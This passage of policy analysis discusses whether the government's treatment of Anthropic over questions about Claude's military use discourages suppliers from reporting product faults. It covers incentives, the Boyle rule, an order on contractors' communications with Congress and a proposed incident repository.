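The Anthropic case gives suppliers some reason to be cautious about asking how their products are used. In his risk assessment, Michael held it against the company that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. The government's record does not establish whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the work, about law or about ethics. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. If officials can treat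 a question as a sign of hostility, suppliers may ask fewer questions and learn less about how their products fail.

In a hypothetical example, a company that expects $100 million in profit from a contract discovers a fault. If it says nothing, it faces a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $40 million, so silence costs $4 million on average. Reporting the fault is more profitable only if it raises the chance of losing the contract by less than four percentage points. The *Boyle* rule encourages reporting, because a contractor that hides a known danger from the government loses its protection from lawsuits. There is no published case of a supplier withholding a warning about a fault because of NSPM-11, and officials may treat private technical warnings differently from a public dispute.

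Congress may also hear less from suppliers. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A supplier could still report a fault to the program office, but that office may have its own reasons to downplay it.

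The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft could make it safer for suppliers to file such reports. If the final law required every supplier to file them, officials would have less reason to treat a report as a sign of disloyalty.
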